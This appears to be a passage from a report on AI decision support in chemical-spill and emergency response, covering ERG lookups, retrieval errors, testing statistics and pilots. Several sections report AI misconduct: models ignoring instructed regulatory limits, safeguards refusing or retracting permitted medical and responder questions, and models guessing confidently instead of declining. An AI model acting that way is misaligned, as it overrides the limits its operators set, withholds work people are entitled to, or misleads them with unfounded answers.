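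| Expert decides, machine checks | Enough to decide alone, and whom to phone after a disagreement | Seconds if they agree, minutes if they don't | Both make the same mistake, or the expert dismisses a correct objection |
| Machine acts, expert can stop it | What normal operation looks like, and how to stop the system | Must be shorter than the time before harm occurs | The expert notices too late |

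A recommendation is most useful when the answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, software might pick one likely substance out of thousands, and the crew can then compare it with the label. An isolation distance takes about as much work to check as to find. To check "1.8 kilometres downwind", the commander has to know the container, the time of day and the wind, and then find the right row of the table. The recommendation therefore saves little work unless the commander approves it without checking. For distances, it is better if the software shows the row and the commander reads off the figure.

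When the expert decides first, the software saves no time, because the expert still does the full job. It does provide a second judgement, which is worth waiting for when nobody can undo the decision, as with the vent and burn at East Palestine. But this arrangement requires an expert who can manage without the software, and many incident commanders know little chemistry.

The machine is suited to acting on its own when a step is both urgent and reversible. For example, a gas detector could close a valve automatically, provided that closing it is safe and someone can reopen it. Sending a warning to every phone in a district is also urgent, but it can't be undone, so it is less suitable for the machine to do alone.

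### How retrieval works

In retrieval, a model looks up and quotes a trusted document before it answers. Jiao, Park and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMate*, describe an assistant that gives the public emergency advice from sources such as FEMA. It works roughly like this:

1. Software cuts the documents into short passages of about 100 tokens, or perhaps 75 words.
2. A separate model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
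3. The system turns the user's question into a vector too, and finds the passages closest to it. SafeMate measures closeness by cosine similarity, (A · B) ÷ (|A| |B|), which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
4. The language model writes an answer from these passages.
5. The system compares the answer with its sources again, and flags or rejects it if they don't support it well enough.

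This works better for ordinary prose than for the ERG. Questions about UN 1016 (carbon monoxide) and UN 1017 (chlorine) may have almost the same vector because they differ by only one digit. A hazmat assistant should therefore look up UN numbers by exact match, as existing apps do. Splitting the text into passages can also separate table values from their headings, leaving "0.3 km" and "1.4 km" without "day" and "night".

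Chen, Tao and colleagues recognised the problem with tables when they built E-KELL, a system for emergency managers in China, described in *Enhancing Emergency Decision-making with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2023). E-KELL stores each fact as a triple, which consists of two things and the relation between them. One triple might link a small chlorine leak at night to a distance of 1.4 kilometres through the relation "protect downwind".

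Triples also let E-KELL combine documents. If one standard links floods to power cuts, and another recommends sending a repair crew after a power cut, the system can infer that a flood may call for a repair crew. That inference may be useful, but a repair that is safe on a dry street could be deadly in floodwater. Chen and colleagues merge and update the facts largely by hand, partly because similar emergencies can need entirely different responses. Someone must also replace the triples whenever a standard changes.

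Emergency commanders and firefighters gave E-KELL's answers average scores just above 9 for accuracy, clarity, conciseness and usefulness as instructions. The answers looked good to people in the field, but the scores don't measure how many distances or prohibitions were wrong.

### Errors that retrieval leaves in place

SafeMate's final check can catch an invented distance but not a real one that applies to a different situation, because that answer still matches its source.

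| Error | Example | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong substance | A pool worker says "chlorine" but means bleach, and the system quotes the entry for chlorine gas | The label or the type of container |
| Wrong table | The system uses the small-spill row for a ruptured tank truck | The assumed container, shown beside the distance |
| Wrong edition | The system quotes a distance that a later ERG has replaced | The edition, shown beside the distance |
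| Wrong units | The system turns 1.7 miles into 1.7 kilometres | The original figure with its unit |
| Wrong setting | The system applies a road-transport distance inside a building | A question about where the leak is |

Chlorine guidance shows how easily an answer can include old figures. For a small spill at night, the 2016 ERG set the downwind protection distance at 1.1 kilometres, and the 2020 edition raised it to 1.4, according to the Chlorine Institute's *CHLOREP Bulletin 2020 ERG Updates* (2020). A third figure, 1.7 miles (2.7 kilometres), appears in WISER's *Chlorine response guidelines* (2021), a 2016 printout from a US reference tool for responders. A system that searched all three documents could support any of these distances with an accurate quotation.

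The way the WISER sheet writes distances could also cause errors. If software drops the word "miles" and assumes kilometres, the protected zone becomes a kilometre too short. The sheet gives the daytime distance as ".4 Miles", without a leading zero, so losing the decimal point would make the distance ten times too long.

### A chlorine leak, screen by screen

Suppose a pool-supply van stops at the roadside half an hour before sunset, and the driver phones to report that "chlorine" is leaking. The screens below show a hypothetical design. Their distances come from the 2020 ERG, so nobody should use them in a real incident.

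The first screen shows what the driver might mean:

> **Substance not confirmed**
> Caller's word: "chlorine"
> Chlorine gas, UN 1017
> Hypochlorite solution (liquid pool chlorine), UN 1791
> Hypochlorite mixed with acid, which can release chlorine gas

The second screen has a question that separates the candidates:

> **Is it leaking from a gas cylinder or a liquid container?**
> If you can read the label from a safe place, what number is on it?

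Asking about the cloud's colour would be less reliable here, because low sun or yellow street lighting could mislead the crew. The crew uses binoculars to read 1017 on a single cylinder. The system repeats "1017, chlorine", and the officer confirms that this matches the label.

The third screen quotes the official entry. Ordinary software copies the text from the database, so the language model has no chance to reword it:

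> **UN 1017, chlorine: Guide 124**
> Poisonous gas, oxidizer, corrosive
> Source: ERG 2024
> For transport incidents, not spills at facilities

This information comes from NOAA's *UN/NA 1017*. The last line would matter if the driver had already carried the cylinder into the pool's plant room. In that case, the system should not go on to the distance as if the cylinder were still leaking in the van on the road.

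The fourth screen gives the distances together with their source and assumptions:

> **Isolate 60 m (200 ft) in all directions**
> Protect downwind: 0.3 km (0.2 mi) by day, 1.4 km (0.9 mi) at night
> Source: ERG 2020, small spills. **Replaced by a newer edition**
> Assumes one small container
> **Sunset is in 30 minutes. Consider the night distance.**

The protected square covers 0.09 square kilometres by day and 1.96 at night, almost 22 times as much. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Emergency Response Guidebook 2012* (2012) advises that the night distance may be more appropriate for a spill near sunset, because the gas mixes with the air and disperses more slowly. Just before sunset, software that only checked whether the sun was up would use the day distance of 0.3 kilometres without warning that the night distance may be more appropriate.

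The screen also needs a clock. An older edition's *Introduction to the Table of Initial Isolation and Protective Action Distances* says the distances cover areas the gas is likely to affect in the first 30 minutes and could increase with time. If the leak continues, the system should prompt the commander to review the distance before the 30 minutes are up. If the leak turns out to involve a tank truck, the system should switch to the separate table for large chlorine spills, which is sorted by container and wind.

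If the crew can't read the number, or finds a drum of acid next to the hypochlorite, a different screen should appear:

> **Substance not confirmed. No single ERG entry applies.**
> Stay upwind and keep people away
> Phone the emergency chemical centre now
> Tell the chemist what you can see before mentioning the candidates above

The content of the third screen should also depend on the country. For a British crew, it should include the emergency action code 2XE. According to the UK Health Security Agency's *Compendium of chemical hazards*, this code calls for fine water spray, breathing apparatus and liquid-tight protective clothing for the whole body.

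The commander in this example needs to distinguish a cylinder from a drum, read a label, and notice when the software has assumed the wrong place or time. A person at the scene can usually do these things better than a language model, and they don't require much knowledge of chemistry.

### Dispatchers want help choosing calls

In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (September 2026), Wilson, Roach and colleagues asked where software would be useful before anyone built it. They spent long periods with the two-person team that sends specialist critical-care crews to patients across Wales. The team watches a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day, about one new call every 43 seconds, and sends crews to an average of 15.

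The team makes three main decisions about a call:

| Decision | Information available | Share of calls that get this far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open the call? | One line in the list | All |
| Find out more from the scene? | The call-taker's notes | More than half |
| Send a crew? | Live audio, or a conversation with someone at the scene | Less than 2% |

Staff wanted help only with the first decision. On a busy day the list may contain 250 calls, fewer than 50 of which fit on the screen. Both people may also have to look away while they coordinate crews, sometimes for more than half an hour. Wilson and colleagues therefore plan to add a simple score to the existing list. Unlike the Copenhagen alert, a score doesn't interrupt anyone. It also needs no fixed threshold, so staff can open as many calls as they have time for.

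The staff had good reasons for not wanting software to suggest whether to send a crew. They felt that human oversight would mean little unless they reviewed the same information as the software, which would take up much of the time the software was supposed to save. They also expected software to be wordy and hard to question, whereas a colleague can explain a judgement in a few words. Much of the information they need is not in any database, such as which crew has faulty equipment today. They can also follow up on background sounds, for example by asking whether a baby heard crying during a call about a choking child is the patient.

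An earlier attempt to help with the first decision had failed. The ambulance service let call-takers flag calls that might need critical care, but they flagged many unsuitable calls and missed many suitable ones, so the service removed the feature. Software could make the same mistakes, and they could be harder to correct because staff may never open a call with a low score. The team would need to open some low-scoring calls at random to discover which suitable ones the software had missed.

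Wilson and colleagues observed one small team and have not yet reported whether a score improves its decisions. Still, the study suggests that software could play a similar role in chemical response by moving possible leaks up the list so that a person looks at them sooner. This seems safer than having the software decide what has leaked.

### Ambulance crews want help with much more

Ambulance clinicians in the United States were more ambitious about AI. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them and grouped their ideas into 11 uses. Some were clerical, such as transcribing speech, recording when things happened and drafting reports. Others were closer to treatment, including following protocols, calculating doses, interpreting heart traces, suggesting diagnoses and checking a drug before someone gives it.

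However, the interviewers had asked them to imagine an AI that was 100% accurate. The list therefore shows where a perfect assistant would be welcome, not what these clinicians would accept from a real one. When they discussed real systems, they had many concerns:

| Concern | Clinicians who raised it, out of 25 |
| --- | --- |
| Inaccurate or invented answers | 19 |
| Extra mental load or disruption | 15 |
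| Lack of human judgement and sense of context | 13 |
| Privacy and handling of patient data | 13 |
| Loss of professional autonomy | 11 |
| Over-reliance and loss of skill | 9 |
| Liability when the AI is wrong | 9 |
| Lost connections and other failures | 7 |

Four clinicians mentioned that AI would take time to use, especially if they had to check its answers against another source. This delay is the main weakness of having a machine recommend and a person approve. Hou and colleagues suggest that the software adapt to the situation by collecting data silently during a cardiac arrest and offering suggestions only on calmer calls.

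Clinicians rarely suggested using AI when arriving at the scene and first meeting the patient, but nearly all the ideas listed in the paper apply to assessing and treating patients there. This contradicts the paper's claim that clinicians rarely imagined using AI for assessment and treatment at the scene. In a chemical leak, the moment similar to arrival is when the first crew decides where to stop and checks whether it can see the label.

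The Welsh and American studies agree most clearly that software should not interfere with people's work. An assistant that records times and gas readings could help a hazmat crew without influencing any decision, and a wrong timestamp is usually less dangerous than a wrong distance.

### A fire agent that uses a temperature model

Language models are poor substitutes for physical measurements, but they can explain the output of a model that uses those measurements. *Integrating Smart Fire Forecast with LLM-Powered Emergency Response* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for fires in buildings that divides the work this way.

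A temperature model takes readings from six sensors and estimates the temperature throughout a four-part building. If one sensor fails, the model estimates the missing readings from recent readings by the other five. The researchers trained and tested it on 60 simulated fires, which combined four ignition points, three intensities and five arrangements of open doors. GPT-4o answers questions in ordinary language. If a question requires a calculation, it writes a program, runs it with restricted access to the computer, and corrects the program if it crashes.

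The restrictions protect the computer, and the correction step catches programs that don't run. Neither catches a program that runs but gives the wrong answer, for example because it mixes up two rooms.

The team also set a real fire in a full-size building, using petrol in a tray 50 centimetres square. They kept it small for safety, and the temperature peaked at only about 62°C. The model reproduced the general pattern but predicted the peak slightly late when one sensor was missing.

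To test the advice, Xie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with an action plan that they had written themselves. The scores show how closely each answer resembled the plan:

| What GPT-4o received | Overlap in single words (BLEU) | Similarity of meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No data about the fire | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Six sensor readings | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| The temperature map | 0.31 | 0.32 |

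Live data clearly made the answers more specific. But without any data, GPT-4o replied that it had too little information to make decisions about individual rooms, and that crews should confirm conditions before considering a brief look inside. This sensible answer got the lowest score. The room temperatures in the reference plan are also much closer to those in the map-based answer than to the sensor readings, so the comparison probably favours the map.

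A larger problem is that the advice depends on temperature. The agent allowed cautious entry to a room at 41°C, but such a room may be full of toxic smoke. A chemical version would need gas readings and a dispersion model, and should label any estimated readings as such. Xie and colleagues have not yet tested what happens when several sensors fail at once, which seems likely in a serious fire or explosion.

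### Language models in plant supervision

Control engineers have reached a similar view of how language models should be used. In *Large Language Models in Sensor-Driven Control Systems*, Aghaee and Shaker (2026) reviewed 118 publications and ranked the possible roles by how directly a model's output affects equipment. They consider interpretation, supervision, diagnosis and engineering support the most ready for use, and direct control the least ready.

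Their reasoning follows the layers of a control system. At the bottom, fast controllers keep quantities such as pressure and temperature near their targets. These controllers need predictable timing and reliable arithmetic, and engineers can often prove that they will remain stable. A language model can be slow and can give different answers to the same input, and engineers have no such proof for it. Higher layers deal with alarms, procedures and operators' questions, where a language model's ability to understand text helps.

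At a plant that stores chlorine, an operator might use a language model to identify a probable common cause of six alarms and find the relevant procedure. A conventional safety system would close the valve when a detector reached its limit, whether or not the language model was working. The operator would have time to question the model's diagnosis because the urgent step, closing the valve, wouldn't depend on it.

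This ranking is a judgement from the literature and isn't based on accident rates. Supervision also isn't safe in itself, because if an operator adjusts the plant based on the model's wrong diagnosis, the effect can be the same as if the model had adjusted it directly.

### Can instructions keep a model in a supporting role?

A developer might try to enforce the division of work by telling the model to support the expert and never direct them. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) found this unreliable. The study based its instructions on guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Under that guidance, software for clinicians can avoid regulation as a device if it gives general information and shows the basis for it, but not if it gives specific directions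 in an emergency.

The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama 3 to stay within these limits. They then described five emergencies, including a cardiac arrest and an opioid overdose, and repeated each one five times. GPT-4 gave a specific diagnosis or treatment in all 25 answers, and Llama 3 did so in 13. When the user added a plea from a desperate intern, the counts fell to 20 and 9.

Giving directions can be helpful. A bystander at an overdose needs to hear "give naloxone", and a vague answer could be fatal. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but their table lists aspirin as Llama 3's advice for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat anaphylaxis or an overdose, and it can be dangerous in a stroke caused by bleeding, so either the table or the judgement seems to be wrong.

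The study appeared in a journal as *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), but both models it tested date from May 2024, so its results can't show how a late-2026 model would respond. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that ChatGPT Health, a newer OpenAI product, covers diagnosis from symptoms without real safeguards and that the FDA should intervene. They make a legal argument and do not repeat the experiment. Repeating it would take only 75 answers per model, so a fire service could reasonably require a supplier to do so.

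Even a model that passed might behave differently after an update, so it is safer to enforce the limits in the surrounding software. In the chlorine example, the language model can suggest candidates and questions, but only the database can fill in the distance and only the officer can confirm the substance.

### Could chemical-weapons safeguards block a firefighter?

AI companies try to stop their models from helping people make or use chemical weapons, but some of the chemicals that can be used as weapons also travel by road and rail every day. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, and the ERG's distance table includes certain chemical warfare agents as well as industrial gases. "How far will chlorine spread downwind tonight?" is an ordinary question for an incident commander, but it could also come from someone planning an attack.

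It is unclear how often current models refuse responders' questions about toxic gases. Overall refusal rates wouldn't show this, because such questions are a tiny share of what people ask. A useful test would put real questions from responders about chlorine, phosgene and nerve agents to the product an emergency service plans to buy. It should count incomplete answers as well as refusals, since a commander may not notice that a safeguard has removed one line.

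A safeguard can also remove an answer after it has started to appear. In the study by Weissman and colleagues, Llama 3 did this in 4 of 10 answers to routine preventive-care questions in family medicine and psychiatry, giving advice and then replacing it with "Sorry I can't help you with this request right now." A commander who read a distance before it disappeared might remember it wrongly.

Typing "I am a firefighter" is poor proof of identity because anyone can do it. A company could instead verify fire services and give their accounts different limits. Responders rarely need to know how to make a substance, so blocking questions about synthesis should do them little harm. The ERG entry is already public, so it should come straight from the database and stay on the screen even if the language model refuses to discuss it.

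### Outages and records

The system also has to work where there is no signal. One clinician in Hou's study predicted that if an AI tool lost its connection in the field, "no one's ever going to take it out again". Hou and colleagues recommend keeping essential functions on the device and synchronising data when the connection returns. For a hazmat crew, this means storing the full ERG on the device, with its edition clearly marked, and carrying the printed book. The Hong Kong fire agent relies on a language model in the cloud, which could become unavailable if a fire damages the building's network.

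A partial outage may be more dangerous than a complete one. If the wind feed stops but the last reading stays on the screen, a commander may assume it is current. The system should show the age of each reading and remove any recommendation that depends on missing data. Crews should also practise with the software switched off, to test the fallback and maintain their lookup skills.

For each decision, the log should contain:

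- the caller's or responder's original words, and any audio
- the candidates and questions the system displayed
- the exact entry, edition, units and assumptions on the screen
- the time and age of the sensor readings
- who confirmed or overrode the output, and when

Without a copy of the screen, investigators couldn't tell whether a commander who chose 0.3 kilometres had seen the warning about sunset.

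Responders may object to such detailed records. Two clinicians in Hou's study worried about surveillance and micromanagement, and the researchers suggest letting clinicians control how their data is shared. Such control is reasonable for training and performance reviews. But after a death, an investigator needs the complete log, including any parts that embarrass the crew or the supplier, so neither should be able to edit or withhold it.

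## How much testing would justify how much trust?

A fire service that buys a hazmat assistant has to tell its crews when they can rely on it. The goal is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as much as its reliability on the task at hand justifies. A commander who rechecks every ERG entry wastes time if ordinary software copies those entries correctly. But when the same product guesses at the identity of an unlabelled gas, its record of correct ERG entries does not justify believing the guess. Testing therefore has to measure the failure rate for each task separately.

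### How many cases without a failure?

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases. If the cases are independent, the probability that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the test must be so long that a system that bad would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. The table gives the exact number of cases, and how many more the test needs if the system fails once or twice along the way:

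| Failure rate to rule out | Cases with no failure | Cases with one failure | Cases with two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The 95% is easy to misread. If 20 suppliers each sell a system that fails 1% of the time, about one of them will pass the 299-case test by luck, and that supplier will advertise the result. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that a system can also look more reliable than it is if the supplier chooses an alarm's threshold after seeing the test data.

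Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who has watched a system run for a year without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should expect only a 50% chance that it will run for another year without failing. Strong earlier evidence can improve those odds, but someone has to gather it.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that determines when a self-driving car should intervene. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. The paper finds that records that count failures without giving their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. This is another reason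 to count a hazmat assistant's distances that are too short separately from those that are too long.

### Why 299 cases can be worth far fewer

The formula assumes that every case is independent and has the same chance of failure. Salako and Muhammad describe independence as approximate at best, because one decision by the software often resembles the last. Suppose a test contains 30 spills, each worded in ten ways. If, for each spill, the system gets either all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the 300 questions count as only 30 independent cases, and a perfect score rules out only failure rates above 9.5%. ChEmREF has a similar weakness, since its 2,400 advice questions cover only 100 chemicals.

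A low overall failure rate can hide a high failure rate in unusual incidents. Suppose that 98% of incidents are routine and the system fails in 0.1% of those, but that it fails in 30% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 0.7%, so a claim of "below 1%" would be true but useless to a crew facing an unusual incident, such as a mixture of leaking drums. A test of 299 typical incidents would include about six unusual ones, and six correct answers rule out only failure rates above 39%. To rule out a 5% failure rate in unusual incidents, a service needs correct answers in 59 unusual cases out of 59, however many routine ones it has already tested.

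Littlewood and Strigini point out that a test predicts reliability only if its cases are statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment into a prediction for another. An AI assistant's good record on road tanker incidents is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle ammonia leaks in ice rinks.

Changes to the system also affect how much testing is needed. Suppose it fails on case 50 of a planned 299 and the supplier fixes the fault. Starting again from zero would take 299 more cases. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the fix changed nothing. By the figures in the table above, this would take 423 more cases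 (473 − 50). If the failure came late, at case 250 for instance, starting again would take longer by this simple count, so a careful buyer would use whichever rule requires more cases.

Both rules assume that the fix did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make software worse without limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. An update to a language model may change far more than one fault. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that hospitals do not always know when a supplier has changed a model. A fire service should insist on a fixed version and repeat its tests, including some questions the supplier has never seen, after every change.

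A supplier may reply that its earlier updates were all fine. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this argument. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four good updates, the chance that the fifth is bad is therefore one in six.

### Can testing show that a system almost never fails?

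Showing by testing that a system has a very low failure rate can take impractically many cases. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, works through the sort of requirement that applies to aircraft controls, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

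Fixing faults during the test doesn't help enough, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones stay hidden. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, almost 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures by a factor of less than four. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

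Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of 1.14 million years. A hazmat assistant may be such a system, since a fire service might consult it twice a month, while a computer could test it on thousands of questions a day.

The difficulty then lies in the questions and their answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the source of correct answers could be trusted. If an answer key is wrong about one spill in 1,000, even a perfect match with it can't show that the system fails less often than that. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million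 would also take three million realistic spills with reliable answers, which nobody has.

Littlewood and Strigini say that the level of reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. They deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, although many people cite them for one. When the required reliability can't be demonstrated, they see three honest options: not using the system, using it with limited confidence, or accepting a lower requirement at first and openly treating this as a political decision about risk.

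A hazmat assistant that supports a commander probably doesn't need to be as reliable as aircraft controls. If crews now choose the wrong distance in 5% of incidents, a system that reduced this to 1% would be a large improvement. Collecting 299 good test cases is also feasible.

### From benchmark to daily use

The number of cases matters less if they are the wrong kind. Written questions can show that a system knows the ERG, but not that a tired commander will use it well. A fire service could collect evidence in stages, each with more at risk than the one before:

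| Stage | What happens | What a good result would justify | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | The system answers written questions with known answers | Trying it on real records | How it copes with confused reports |
| Past cases | Staff replay recorded calls and incident logs | Trying it in exercises | Facts that nobody recorded |
| Exercises with responders | Crews use it in staged incidents, some with planted errors | A silent trial | How crews behave in real danger |
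| Silent trial | The system processes live incidents, but the people deciding don't see its output | Showing the output to some crews | Whether the output improves decisions |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which incidents get the system | Routine use for the tasks tested | Rare harms and later versions |
| Monitored use | Crews use it, and reviewers check a sample | Continuing, or adding one task at a time | Errors that nobody notices |

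A bad result is useful at any stage. If a system fails the benchmark, there is no point in exercises.

Past cases are less realistic than they seem, because the log usually dates from after the crew had identified the chemical. Testers should give the system only what the crew knew at the time. They should also avoid famous accidents, since a language model may have been trained on the investigation report.

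Exercises, unlike real incidents, can show how often people catch the system's mistakes, which is the share d in the earlier error model. If the organisers plant 29 wrong answers and crews catch all of them, that rules out a catch rate of 90% or less. The planted errors should be spread over different days, because someone who has already seen five that day will check the next answer more carefully than they would after a year of correct ones.

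A silent trial is the safest way to find out whether the system works on live incidents, because the system can't mislead anyone. But a service with two chemical leaks a month would need about twelve and a half years to collect 299 cases. Twenty such services could do it together in under eight months, provided they all used the same version of the system. A silent trial also withholds the system's correct answers from crews who might have needed them.

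Only a comparison with and without the system shows whether it helps its users. The Copenhagen model did as well on live calls as on recorded ones, yet its alerts made no significant difference to what dispatchers did. A randomised trial on real spills would need about 870 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 10% to 5%, which would take 36 years at two incidents a month. A randomised trial on staged incidents is more practical, and for chemical response it may provide the best evidence anyone can get in a reasonable time.

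Outcomes can also mislead once a system is in use. Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that the braking was necessary. Similarly, if nobody is hurt after an evacuation, the distance may have been right, too long, or too short, with harm avoided only because the wind turned. Reviewers need to compare the system's answer with the facts of the incident, not only with what happened to the people nearby.

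### What would Utah's first 500 patients show?

Utah's prescribing pilots use stages of this kind. In October 2026, the state let an AI from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the AI can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin. The pilot accepts mild to moderate acne and refers harder cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

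The physicians' role shrinks as the number of patients grows. The second column below comes from the company's own description, as reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The last column applies the formula for a clean record.

| Patients | What physicians do | Failure rate that a clean record would rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 3.0% or more |
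| Up to the 500th | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% or more |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Depends on the size of the sample |

After 100 patients without a failure, the AI could still be failing one patient in 34, and after 500, one in 168. If the treatment caused a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among the first 500.

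Nolla doesn't need a clean record to move on, however. According to ABC News, its targets include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must also approve in writing. Five disagreements in the first 100 cases would meet the agreement target, but the true disagreement rate could still be about 10%. Some disagreements will be harmless, since two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams. But the physicians see the AI's prescription before they judge it, so automation bias may raise the agreement rate. Having them write their own prescription first for some patients would be more informative.

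This is probably enough testing for acne creams, because most mistakes will cause irritation or leave the acne untreated, and patients can message a physician at any time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits the state's commitment. The permission lasts 12 months and doesn't count as an endorsement, and the company can't disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs. The same 500 cases would be much weaker support for an AI that chose evacuation distances without a commander's approval, because a 0.5% failure rate there could kill people.

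Utah does ask for more evidence when the drugs are riskier. Another company, Legion, uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician must check the first 250 requests before renewal and agree with the AI on more than 98% of them, then check the next 1,000 after renewal and agree on more than 99%. A record with no failures would rule out failure rates above 1.2% after the first stage and above 0.24% after the second.

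The assessment of a third pilot depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. About three months after the pilot started, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the state knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A physician or other licensed practitioner was still authorising every request.

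Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical board still signed a letter asking for the pilot to be suspended, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that nobody had consulted it, and argued that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. A pilot could have a perfect record by its own measures and still make care worse in this way, because the harm would not appear as an incident in a three-month report and might not appear as a disagreement if the physician sees only the renewal request.

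### Why a system should admit that it doesn't know

A system can reduce its failures by declining to answer when it is unsure. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has found that some leading models instead guess on more than half of the factual questions they can't answer correctly.

That share is not an error rate, because it leaves out the questions that a model answers correctly. Suppose model A knows 80% of the answers and guesses on 60% of the rest, while model B knows only 60% but guesses on 5% of the rest:

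| | Right | Wrong | Declines to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Model B | 60% | 2% | 38% |

Model A would score higher on most benchmarks, since they usually give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". But a crew can phone a chemist if it gets no answer, and may not know that it needs to if the answer is wrong. If a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as no answer, model B is the better choice.

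The same comparison shows when a system should answer at all. If a wrong answer does harm w and no answer does harm c, the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c/w. For example, if a wrong distance is 50 times as bad as a call to a chemist, the system should give a distance only when it is more than 98% sure. This works only if its confidence is accurate, so that answers it rates as 98% certain are right about 98% of the time. Testers can check this by grouping its answers by stated confidence and counting the errors in each group.

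A supplier should report how often the system declined to answer as well as how often it failed, because a system that declined every question would never give a wrong distance. The 299 cases must all be ones the system answered, so if it declines half the time, the test needs about 600 questions.

Tests of general knowledge show that a leading model may guess more often than it declines to answer. They don't measure how often it would guess during a spill, especially if it could search the ERG. A buyer should therefore test the model on questions with no single answer, such as one about a gas that nobody has identified, and count a confident reply as a failure.

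### Monitoring what different tasks have in common

Monitoring usually covers one task at a time, which made sense when each medical AI did a single job. A language model may do dozens of jobs in the same hospital, and each may produce too few errors to reveal a pattern. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which looks for errors across all the tasks that rely on the same general ability, such as summarising, extracting facts, translating or retrieving documents.

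In their example, a hospital uses a model to write hospital stay summaries, consultation notes, and discharge instructions for patients. Reviewers occasionally find information missing from each type of document. They notice that the model leaves things out when the input is too long only after they combine their findings from all three tasks, and one change then fixes all three.

The gain is partly statistical. Suppose three tasks each normally have one error per 100 checked outputs, and this month each has three. Chance alone would produce three or more errors in any one task about 8% of the time, but nine or more across all three tasks only about 0.4% of the time.

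A fire service could use this too. If one model summarises emergency calls, drafts handovers to hospitals and shortens ERG guides, omissions in the summaries or handovers would be a reason to check the shortened guides for missing prohibitions. Calls come in every day, so the fault might appear in the call summaries long before the next chemical leak. Kellogg and colleagues also suggest that institutions share their records of errors and fixes, which would help even more in a field where each service sees so few incidents.

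The proposal includes no trial, and its example is hypothetical. It relies heavily on other language models to screen outputs, and people have to check those models too. Pooling can also hide a fault that affects only one task, such as reading the wrong row of a distance table. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses, such as a model that recommends treatments without a human in the loop, will probably still need their own monitoring. Software that sets isolation distances surely belongs in the same class. Kellogg and colleagues also stress that monitoring does not replace evaluating a system before anyone uses it.

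### Can asking for proof cost lives?

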